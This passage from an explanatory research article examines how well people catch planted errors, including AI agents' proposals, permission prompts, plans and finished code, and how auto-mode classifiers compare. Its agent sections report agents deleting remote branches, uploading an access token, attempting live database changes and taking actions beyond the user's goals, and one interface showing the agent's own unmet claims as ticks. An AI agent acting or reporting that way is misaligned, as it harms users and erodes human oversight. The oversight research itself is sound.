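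The formula also assumes that the results are independent. Neuman and colleagues' 143 comparisons of different guns came from at most 51 cases, and one damaged bullet can spoil several comparisons in the same case, so the comparisons provide less information than 143 independent tests would.

When the reviewer misses some of the planted errors, the catch rate is uncertain in both directions, often by a wide margin. Finding 15 of 20 is a catch rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. In Mills's example, the total number of real errors could therefore be about 33 to 59, with 3 to 29 still hidden.

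A tester needs far fewer planted errors to expose a poor reviewer than to certify a good one. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 90% would miss 5 or more out of 10 planted errors only about once in 600 tests. If a reviewer misses that many, the tester can be fairly sure her catch rate is below 90%, at least for flaws like the planted ones.

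## How often do reviewers catch planted errors?

Journal reviewers usually miss most of the errors planted in manuscripts. For *The effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. About half (221) returned a report, commenting on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. None spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. Martyn (2011) retold the story in *Peer review* as an imaginary conversation between Socrates and a journal editor, who says that quite a lot of the reviewers found nothing and that a few wrote angry letters when they learned about the test.

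Godlee and colleagues tested whether referees would find more weaknesses if they didn't know who had written the paper, or if they had to sign their reports. Neither change made a significant difference, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names may have changed the recommendations, however. Referees who didn't know the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.0 times). If the effect is real, knowing the names made referees more likely to recommend rejection without making them better at finding flaws.

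Referees in the trial who didn't know they were in a study did not perform significantly differently from the others. That is mildly reassuring, since people can be more careful when they know they are being tested. But the other referees presumably knew only that someone was studying peer review, which is a weaker warning than knowing that a paper contains planted errors.

In the same year, Baxt and colleagues sent referees an invented manuscript with deliberate errors. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of the referees did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

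In a larger test, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal, the same three papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). In every paper, they most often noticed biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that could favour one treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest.

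The referees also differed in how many errors they reported. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the lowest of the three averages. If every referee had the same chance of finding a given error, and found each one independently of the other errors, the standard deviation could have been at most about 1.4. So some referees were more skilled or more patient than others, or at least wrote down more of what they noticed.

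### Did training help?

Training reviewers helped a little, for a while. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes the BMJ study, a randomised trial in which some reviewers attended a workshop, others worked through a self-taught package, and a control group got no training. Afterwards, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group. Six months later, the advantage was no longer apparent, according to a summary on the website of ASAPbio, a group that promotes open publishing in biology. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at 10 studies of training for referees and concluded that it may slightly improve how well they detect errors.

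Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, although they spent no longer on their reviews. The trial included no sound papers, so it is unclear whether the training would also have made reviewers harsher on those.

Martyn's Socrates suggests that the low scores may be the editors' fault, since they ask untrained people to do a difficult job. The training trial only partly supports him. Short courses are probably not enough, but none of these studies tested long ones.

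### From errors found to papers stopped

The share of errors that referees catch can differ from the share of flawed papers they catch, because one major error can be enough to justify rejecting a paper. A referee with a 29% chance of noticing each of nine errors has a 95% chance of noticing at least one. Real referees would do worse, because those who overlook one error are more likely to overlook the next. For a paper with a single major error, the 29% is a better guide, and about seven referees in ten would miss it. Two referees working separately would both miss it about half the time, and more often if it is the kind of error that most people overlook.

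Authors can also submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Martyn's editor concedes that persistent authors will very probably find a journal in the end, since an index of biomedical journals listed more than 3,000. If each journal rejects a bad paper 80% of the time, the paper has an 89% chance of being accepted within ten submissions.

None of these studies measured a false-rejection rate, because every referee received a paper with errors in it. Referees couldn't score well by condemning everything, since they had to name the actual flaws, but the scores don't show how often they objected to parts of the paper that were fine. An older experiment by Peters and Ceci, which Martyn's editor calls notorious, comes closest to testing this. They resubmitted published papers after changing the authors' names and institutions, and found biases related to reputation.

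### Airport screeners and firearms examiners

Airport security screeners take planted-error tests during normal shifts. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun or a knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener flags it. It then displays a message that the threat wasn't real, so nobody has to search the passenger. Almost all real bags are harmless, so the share of real bags she flags is close to her false-rejection rate. The test measures only how well she reads X-ray images, so it doesn't show whether her colleagues would find a weapon under someone's clothes.

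Undercover testers can check the whole checkpoint by trying to carry mock weapons through it. According to 2015 news reports of leaked results, testers for the US Department of Homeland Security succeeded in most attempts. The department kept the details secret, so outsiders can't tell how well the testers hid the items. The leaked results also didn't include how often the same staff stopped harmless passengers, but that figure hardly matters when the failure rate is so high.

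The Houston firearms examiners, by contrast, made no false matches in 143 disguised comparisons of different guns. If the comparisons were independent, that would rule out a false-match rate above about 2% with 95% confidence. Counting each of the 51 cases once raises the limit to about 6%. The examiners could answer "inconclusive," which helped them avoid false matches.

The gap between the Houston examiners and the journal referees probably has more to do with the task than with the people. An examiner looks at two objects to answer one question, while a referee has to search a whole manuscript for a problem that may not be there. According to Martyn, referees also get a couple of hours, no pay and almost no thanks.

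### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI system

To test whether people treat a computer's errors differently from a person's, researchers have to show everyone the same error and change only who is said to have made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* with teachers in Greece (1,339 of them, according to the news site Silicon Canals). Each teacher saw a student's answer in their own subject, a checklist showing which parts were right, and a score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that an AI system had given the score, and others that a colleague had.

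The score of 5 was always wrong. It was too harsh in half of the design, where the answer deserved an 8, and too lenient in the other half, where the answer deserved a 2. The teacher then gave her own final grade. Goulas and colleagues measured how far this grade was from the correct one, a distance they call the grading fairness gap.

When the score was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger with the AI label than with the human one. When the score was too lenient, the gap did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the labels.

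Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the harsh result as a lower likelihood of correction, which isn't quite what a distance measures. The gap would grow if more teachers left the 5 alone, but also if the same number changed it and each moved it a little less. The effect may also be smaller than 22% sounds. A 5 left alone is 3 points too low, so unless many teachers marked the work down even further, the average gap with the AI label was at most 3 points, and the label added at most about half a point. If the average gap was 1 point when a colleague had given the score, it was 1.22 points when the AI had.

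The teachers also rated the original grader on ability, comprehension, fairness, good intent and responsibility, and these ratings may help explain why the label mattered in only one direction. In the harsh case, higher ratings for the AI system's ability and responsibility explained more than half of the effect. Megalokonomou thinks that people read strictness as competence. That may be right, but the researchers could randomly assign only the labels, not the ratings, so teachers may have rated a grader highly because they had already accepted its grade.

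The teachers' stated views on AI in general were a poor guide to what they did. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that they considered AI less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and that most didn't want to use it. Those who deferred most to a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology.

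No teacher saw a correct score, so the experiment has no false-rejection rate. Including both harsh and lenient errors helps a little, because a teacher who always added three points would fix the harsh errors but make the lenient ones worse. Each teacher also made only one decision, with a checklist that nearly gave away the answer. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), a plan that two of the researchers registered in advance, describes an online survey with hypothetical answers, so no student's mark depended on the result.

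### Checking numbers that an AI has extracted

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a routine approval. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, and showed them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote these supposed AI answers by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Experts had already established the right answers.

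Everyone saw the same three tables first, and the researchers used them to create a good or bad first impression of the AI. The researchers scored only the other seven tables. Four of those had a wrong value and three had a correct one.

The catch rate depended heavily on the kind of error. Participants rejected the AI's number 82% of the time when it had a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the time when it was in the table but belonged to another year or category of emissions. They rejected it only 31% of the time when it broke one of the rules for what to count, although the tutorial had explained the rules and every screen showed them at the bottom.

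Participants had even more trouble with a correct value, the AI's figure for BlackBerry, which only 21% accepted. To see that it was right, they had to know that companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways, using either the contracts they have signed or the average for the local grid.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of the false-rejection rate. Participants judged about 67% of the seven tables correctly. If each of the four kinds of error (a slip, the wrong year, the wrong category and a broken rule) appeared once, they caught about 67% of the errors and must also have accepted about 67% of the three correct values. That makes the false-rejection rate about 33% and the counterfactual sensitivity about 0.34. The BlackBerry table accounts for most of the false rejections, and the rate for the other two correct values was probably near 10%.

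The average combines two very different results. On the five tables that needed only careful reading, participants rejected about 79% of the wrong values and 10% of the right ones, a counterfactual sensitivity of nearly 0.7. On the two that needed an understanding of the rules, they did worse than chance, rejecting the wrong value 31% of the time and the right one 79% of the time. With so few tables, the difference could partly reflect which reports the researchers picked, and they say BlackBerry was a poor choice for non-specialists.

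Beck and colleagues also had half of the participants type the correct value whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. The participants who had to type rejected fewer values. They missed more errors but made fewer false rejections, and their accuracy was if anything slightly higher (68% against 66%). This is what one would expect if the extra work made people less willing to reject values but didn't affect their ability to tell right values from wrong ones. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people check and correct the values, so that nobody saves effort by accepting.

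Neither a bonus for the most accurate 10% nor the first impression had a meaningful effect. The bonus was only 75 pence, and few people could expect to win it. But Beck and colleagues think the participants may already have been doing their best, in which case more money would not have helped them with rules they didn't understand.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, some of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation. Those with favourable views missed more errors, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This can be consistent with the result from Greece, where teachers said they distrusted AI but accepted its harsh grades anyway, because the teachers' distrust was an average over the whole group, while Beck and colleagues compared people with each other. The technologically confident teachers showed a similar pattern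 to Beck's enthusiasts.

An auditor would have learned very little from a log of review times. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly, and about the same whether or not the AI's value was correct. In a statistical model that controlled for other differences between participants, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct values.

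The experiment had no group that worked without the AI's suggestions, so it can't show whether people missed the broken rules because they trusted the AI or would have missed them anyway when reading the tables on their own.

### Doctors' messages and mammograms

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area on replies to patients. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with replies that an AI had drafted, and could edit each reply before "sending" it in a simulated inbox. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

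- a misspelt medicine
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccines
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only five flagged the child's symptoms. One doctor corrected all four drafts, which may have been skill or luck. If every doctor had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be a 22% chance that at least one of the 20 caught all four.

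Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine) sent each faulty draft unedited, but at least 13 missed the error. So at least four doctors edited each faulty draft and left the error in. A hospital that used its edit log to check for rubber-stamping would count those doctors as having reviewed the message.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. Neither account of the study reports how often the doctors made one of the 14 sound drafts worse. The study apparently had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, and a tired doctor might have missed the ketoacidosis even without an AI draft.

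A study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues allows a better calculation because it reports results for both correct and incorrect advice. According to the review article *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with a suggested rating beside each one. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

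Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%.

A radiologist who gives the wrong rating when the suggestion is correct must have rejected the suggestion, so the false-rejection rate is 100% minus the first figure. One who gives the right rating when the suggestion is wrong must also have rejected it, but a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and still pick another wrong rating, so the second figure is a minimum for the catch rate. The inexperienced radiologists therefore rejected about 20% of the correct suggestions and at least 20% of the wrong ones. Their counterfactual sensitivity may have been as low as zero, and for the very experienced it was at least 0.28.

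The inexperienced radiologists overrode a fifth of the good advice, so they were not signing without looking. Their overrides may have depended little on whether the advice was good.

### Why the results differ

| Source | Reviewers | Planted errors caught | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 journal referees | 25% | not measured |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 referees for each paper | 29%, 30% and 33% in three papers | not measured |
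| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | 82%, 77% and 31%, by kind of error | about 33%, estimated |
| PcMED Project | 20 doctors | 33% | no figure given |
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | at least 20%, 25% and 46%, by experience | 20%, 19% and 18% |

The results in the table can't be used to rank the reviewers, because the tests differ in the kind of error, the time available and the share of proposals that were bad, which ranged from 100% for the referees to 22% for the doctors. Comparisons within a single experiment are safer.

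Detection depended most on how obvious the error was. The same online workers caught 82% of the slips and 31% of the broken rules. But how obvious an error is depends on the reviewer's task. At least 65% of the doctors missed a misspelt medicine name, though it looks as easy to spot as two confused digits. The online workers had one number to check against a table, and more than half of the numbers they saw were wrong. The doctors had to judge whole messages, most of which were fine, and nobody had told them which word to look at.

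Catch rates also differed between reviewers. Among radiologists reading mammograms from the same set, the very experienced rated at least twice as many correctly as the inexperienced when the advice was wrong. Attitudes to AI mattered among the online workers. Short training courses made only a slight difference to referees, perhaps because a day's course is a poor substitute for years of practice.

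In the Greek experiment, telling people that an AI made the error had an effect in one direction, probably of less than half a point out of ten. No other test in this group compared AI and human labels, so the similar scores of the referees (who read human work) and the doctors (who read AI drafts) don't show whether people check AI work less carefully.

The missing false-rejection rates matter most for the doctors. If they also rewrote a third of the sound drafts, their edits would be as uninformative as the inexperienced radiologists' overrides. But changing "Hello" to "Dear Mrs Jones" doesn't reject a draft, so a tester would have to decide which edits count as rejections before measuring the rate.

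## Do people catch dangerous actions and bad plans proposed by an AI agent?

An AI agent can ask its user for approval at three stages of a job. Before it starts, it can show her a plan. While it works, it can use a *permission prompt* to ask about a single action, such as running a command. At the end, it hands over the finished work, which she accepts or sends back.

Unlike a judge or a referee, the user of an AI agent reviews proposals from a tool she is using to get her own work done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that she has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. Every refusal delays work she wants finished, and the agent produces steps faster than she can check them.

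### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked before it ran a command or changed a file. The company worried mostly about the agent proposing to do more than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal log: the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a remote server, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to run changes on a live database.

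That report put the share of permission prompts that users approve at 93%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put it at 97%. The share rejected more than halved, but users had not necessarily become less careful. The agent may have made fewer bad proposals, or the people still answering prompts may have been a different group. By August, 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The 97% excludes actions that ran without a prompt, which had no reviewer.

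Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A careful user would approve those too, so the company's planted-error test is much better evidence.

### One dangerous command per session

Each of Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a real permission prompt. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

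The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). Anthropic compared the testers with its *auto mode*, in which a classifier, itself an AI model, reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions and decides whether to allow each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. If their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. So the testers mostly caught commands that the classifier also caught. Adding one of them as a second check after the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few prompts a day might do better.

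The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the position of the planted command, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Either way, the later figure may be closer to everyday use, since Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

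Real users may do better than 13.6%, because the testers weren't working in their own codebases. They had nothing to lose and may not have known the project well enough to see what a command would destroy. Real users may also do worse, because the evaluation may have put the testers on their guard, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, unlike many of those in Anthropic's log. The company also had an interest in the result, because the post announced that the automated check would become the default for most of its subscribers. But real users would catch even half of such commands only if the test conditions had cut the catch rate by almost three-quarters.

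Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected ordinary commands. If they rejected about 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code's users reject prompts, their counterfactual sensitivity was about 0.11. That is a little better than rubber-stamping, since they would have been more than four times as likely to block the dangerous command as an ordinary one. After 50 prompts, their sensitivity would be about 0.02.

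The first report gives both error rates for the classifier, but for an earlier version tested on different material. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. The user would know whether she had meant that. People in the planted-error test could not use this kind of knowledge, because they had no project of their own and the commands were dangerous whatever anyone had asked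 for. Some of the 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch such actions.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and another AI model graded the harm. In its first report, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand, and in its August post it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

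### What were the other rejections about?

The 3% and the 13.6% don't fit together if users reject commands only because they are dangerous. Suppose that users never reject a safe command and catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Then the share of prompts that are dangerous is:

b = r / c = 3% / 13.6% = 22%

More than one prompt in five would have to be dangerous, which isn't believable. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, only about 10% of sessions included any refusals by the classifier. If a fifth of the commands were dangerous, almost every reasonably long session would include several.

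Suppose instead that 1% of prompts are dangerous, which may still be too high. Of 1,000 prompts, 10 are dangerous, and users who catch 13.6% of those block one or two. They reject 30 prompts in all, so at least 28 of the rejections are of commands that aren't dangerous. Real users may catch more than the testers did, but that isn't enough to show that most rejections are about danger. Even if they caught 60%, one prompt in 20 would have to be dangerous to account for all 30 rejections.

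Most rejections must therefore have other reasons, many of them probably good. A user might stop a harmless command because the agent is working in the wrong folder, or because she has thought of a better approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, found that people care whether an action is allowed, whether it matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. If any command the user doesn't want counts as bad, most of the 3% may be correct rejections. Anthropic planted only dangerous commands in its test, so the test didn't measure how often people catch other unwanted ones.

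### Actions that nobody asked for

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, planted unwanted actions and measured both rates. The participants, all from outside the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and banking. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's stated goals required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond those goals, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

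The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task and 6% of the required ones. Their counterfactual sensitivity was therefore about 0.54, far higher than any estimate based on Anthropic's figures for its testers. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each action.

The task was easier than a programmer's in several ways. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. There were only 18 prompts, so nobody had time to get into the habit of approving. Seven of the 18 actions were bad by Yan's standard, which regularly reminded participants that the assistant could overstep. But no real money or data was at stake, which may have made them more relaxed about approving.

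The 60% catch rate also depends on which actions count as bad. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for, 88% of these participants approved, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Many people would probably welcome the call, so approving it doesn't show that they weren't paying attention. Excluding the call, the catch rate is 68%.

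A second group of 44 people had help from an AI model, which let 8 of the actions through and left the decision on the other 10 to the user. Those 10 included all 7 bad actions. People approved 46% of the bad actions, slightly more than the 40% that the first group approved without any filtering.

This matters for Claude Code too, because when its classifier blocks an action, the agent may ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. The user is then answering prompts from an agent that has just proposed several actions the classifier flagged as dangerous. If she answers as Anthropic's testers did, she loses the protection that the classifier's 89% represents.

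A third group of 35 people set rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private data), they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". The rules were meant to settle decisions in advance, but 114 of the 140 were "ask". They then approved two-thirds of the bad actions that these rules referred to them, and blocked only 40% of all bad actions. They did worse than the people who decided on every action, even though they saw fewer prompts (an average of 10.9 instead of 18).

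So cutting the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people more careful with the remaining ones, at least over a day this short. Yan cautions that the comparison of approvals isn't a clean experiment, because which prompts these participants saw depended on the rules they had chosen. More cautious participants may have chosen "never" and so dropped out of the count. But the overall 40% includes the actions that "never" blocked and is still the lowest of the three.

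### Why do users reject so many plans?

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, thirteen times the rate for permission prompts. Anthropic presents this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more. They probably do, since a plan arrives while users are thinking about what they want, and a permission prompt interrupts them later.

But programmers also reject safe plans, for example because they want the agent to use a different library or write the tests first. The 39% therefore can't show how many dangerous plans users catch.

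The 39% does show that users are willing to say no at this stage. So if they approve dangerous plans, it is because they don't notice the danger, not because refusing is too much trouble. With permission prompts, either could be the reason.

Plan review clearly worked in one laboratory. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran measurements on an instrument that fires ions at a material to find out what it contains. The agent had to submit its whole measurement plan for approval before it could write the instructions for the instrument. The plan changed substantially over twelve turns of discussion, and one correction fixed a range of movement that would have put every sample position out of reach. At least one other change followed an argument the agent had made, so the human reviewer doesn't deserve all the credit. This is also a single case, reported by the people who ran it, and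 nobody knows what the review missed.

The best experiment on plans is less encouraging. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He and colleagues had 248 people work with an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model by current standards. The agent wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, chosen so that three plans were flawed and three were correct. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

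About half of the participants (127) judged the same six fixed plans. The table gives the share who distrusted each plan and how often the plan led to the right result when the agent carried it out without human help.

| Task | Plan | Participants who distrusted it | Correct outcomes without human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | flawed | 16% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | flawed | 16% | 78% |
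| Television repair booking | flawed | 6% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | correct | 5% | 95% |
| Booking flights | correct | 14% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | correct | 19% | 6% |

On average, participants distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the correct ones. If we treat distrust as rejection, their counterfactual sensitivity was zero.

That is a little unfair to them, because they were answering a question about the outcome, and the plan for the credit card payment usually worked despite its flaw. Slightly more participants distrusted the plans for the two tasks that almost always failed (16% and 19%) than the plans for the two that almost always succeeded (5% and 14%). But more than four in five participants still trusted the plan for the currency trades, which failed every time. It put two trades into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. The participants'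 tutorial had explained the plan format, including how much each step should contain.

He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible. The plans were tidy, numbered and logical, and covered most of what the task required. Saying you trust a plan is also not quite the same as approving it, and participants had little reason to worry with only a few pence of bonus at stake. Someone reviewing a plan for her own project would know better than a stranger what it should include.

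The other 121 participants could edit the plans, and 104 of them changed at least one. Editing is a kind of rejection, since it replaces what the agent proposed. It raised the success rate for the currency trades from zero to about 12%, but it damaged plans that had been fine. When the agent carried out the plan on its own, the alarm task succeeded 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% of the time after people had been able to edit it. Across all six tasks, average plan quality fell slightly.

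The trip to Japan shows a different problem, one that even a perfect review of the plan couldn't solve. The plan was correct, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across the experiment, about a third of the tasks with a high-quality plan ended with the wrong result. People who checked each step as the agent carried it out did better on the Japan task, with about 22% correct instead of about 5%.

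*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, studied how developers supervise coding agents. Several developers assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and judged the quality of its code by how good the plan had looked. Newer agents surely stick to their plans better than one built on GPT-3.5 did, but while this shortcut saves a lot of reading, a developer who relies on it can't tell when the agent departs from the plan.

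### Finished work that looks fine

Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers often check finished work by looking over some of the agent's outputs and its summary of the changes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well programmers find errors at this stage. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

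Participants readily spotted the visible defects, as expected, since they couldn't hand in a task until the checks passed. They fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%), and in four more they recognised it but failed to correct it. Someone approving code only has to accept or reject it, so the catch rate that matters for approval includes those four and is about 45% (32 of 71).

Missing a defect barely lowered participants' confidence. They handed in code with the silent defect still in it 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they were would therefore have revealed almost nothing about whether they had caught the defect. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would have helped a little more, since the same person tended to report more thorough checking on the tasks where they caught the defect.

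A record of what participants did would also have misleadingly suggested diligent review in more than 90% of tasks. They did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but much of it could not have found the defect. In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In five more, participants tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there.

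One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would give the wrong balance, but testing it with a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal the defect. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The longer figure includes time spent repairing the code, so the difference is not clear support for using review time as a measure. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, and neither reliably distinguished people who caught a defect from those who missed it.

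Skill made a clear difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

Two findings suggest that people check more carefully when they have a recent reason to doubt the agent. In the second half of the session, after seeing which of their first three solutions had failed, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that one success may be enough to restore trust, though the last figure comes from only six people and may be due to chance.

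If so, everyday catch rates are probably lower than in this study. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, while a programmer who uses a good agent may see a long run of correct work between errors. The study also gives no false-rejection rate, so we don't know how often people broke correct code.

### Can a better display help?

Programmers can run the code, but the user of an agent that searches the web has to judge its answer from a record of the pages it visited. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of what sort of record helps. All the participants worked for a large technology company and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its user a plan, a log of every action and a series of screenshots.

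In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and supervised it as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six of them, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The log was so long and repetitive that people struggled to follow it again after looking away.

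The second study tested three shorter displays. Participants saw a question, the agent's finished answer and one of the displays, and judged whether the answer was correct.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers not accepted | Counterfactual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 8% | 0.31 |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 17% | 0.35 |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 0% | 0.65 |

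Each display came with its own questions, and each percentage in the first column comes from only 23 judgements, so the ranking is tentative. People's explanations are more persuasive. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart was the best display for showing the process but the worst for showing errors, which fits the results for plans in He and colleagues' experiment. A sensible list of steps reassures people without showing whether the agent carried out each step correctly.

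For the third study, the researchers built an improved interface around the checklist that linked each requirement to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with it and four with the ordinary interface. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers say isn't a meaningful improvement.

We calculated from the published averages that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. That small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers, with two rejected using the ordinary interface and none using the improved one.

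People found errors faster with the improved interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they approved a wrong answer, their average confidence in that verdict was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the ordinary interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements were partly responsible. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so users also saw one beside any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met.

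## When does a planted-error test give the wrong answer?

Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. In Yan's simulated day of email, travel and banking, people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones. Part of that gap may exist because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Anthropic planted one command per session, while 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's test were unwanted.

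Most of the ways a planted-error test can mislead make the reviewer look better than she is, and the mistake carries over into anything calculated from her catch rate. For example, the reviewer who rejects 3% of proposals had a measured catch rate of 40%, which implied that she approves about 3 bad ones in every 100. If she really catches only 25%, the same formula gives about 6.

### Errors are harder to catch when they are rare

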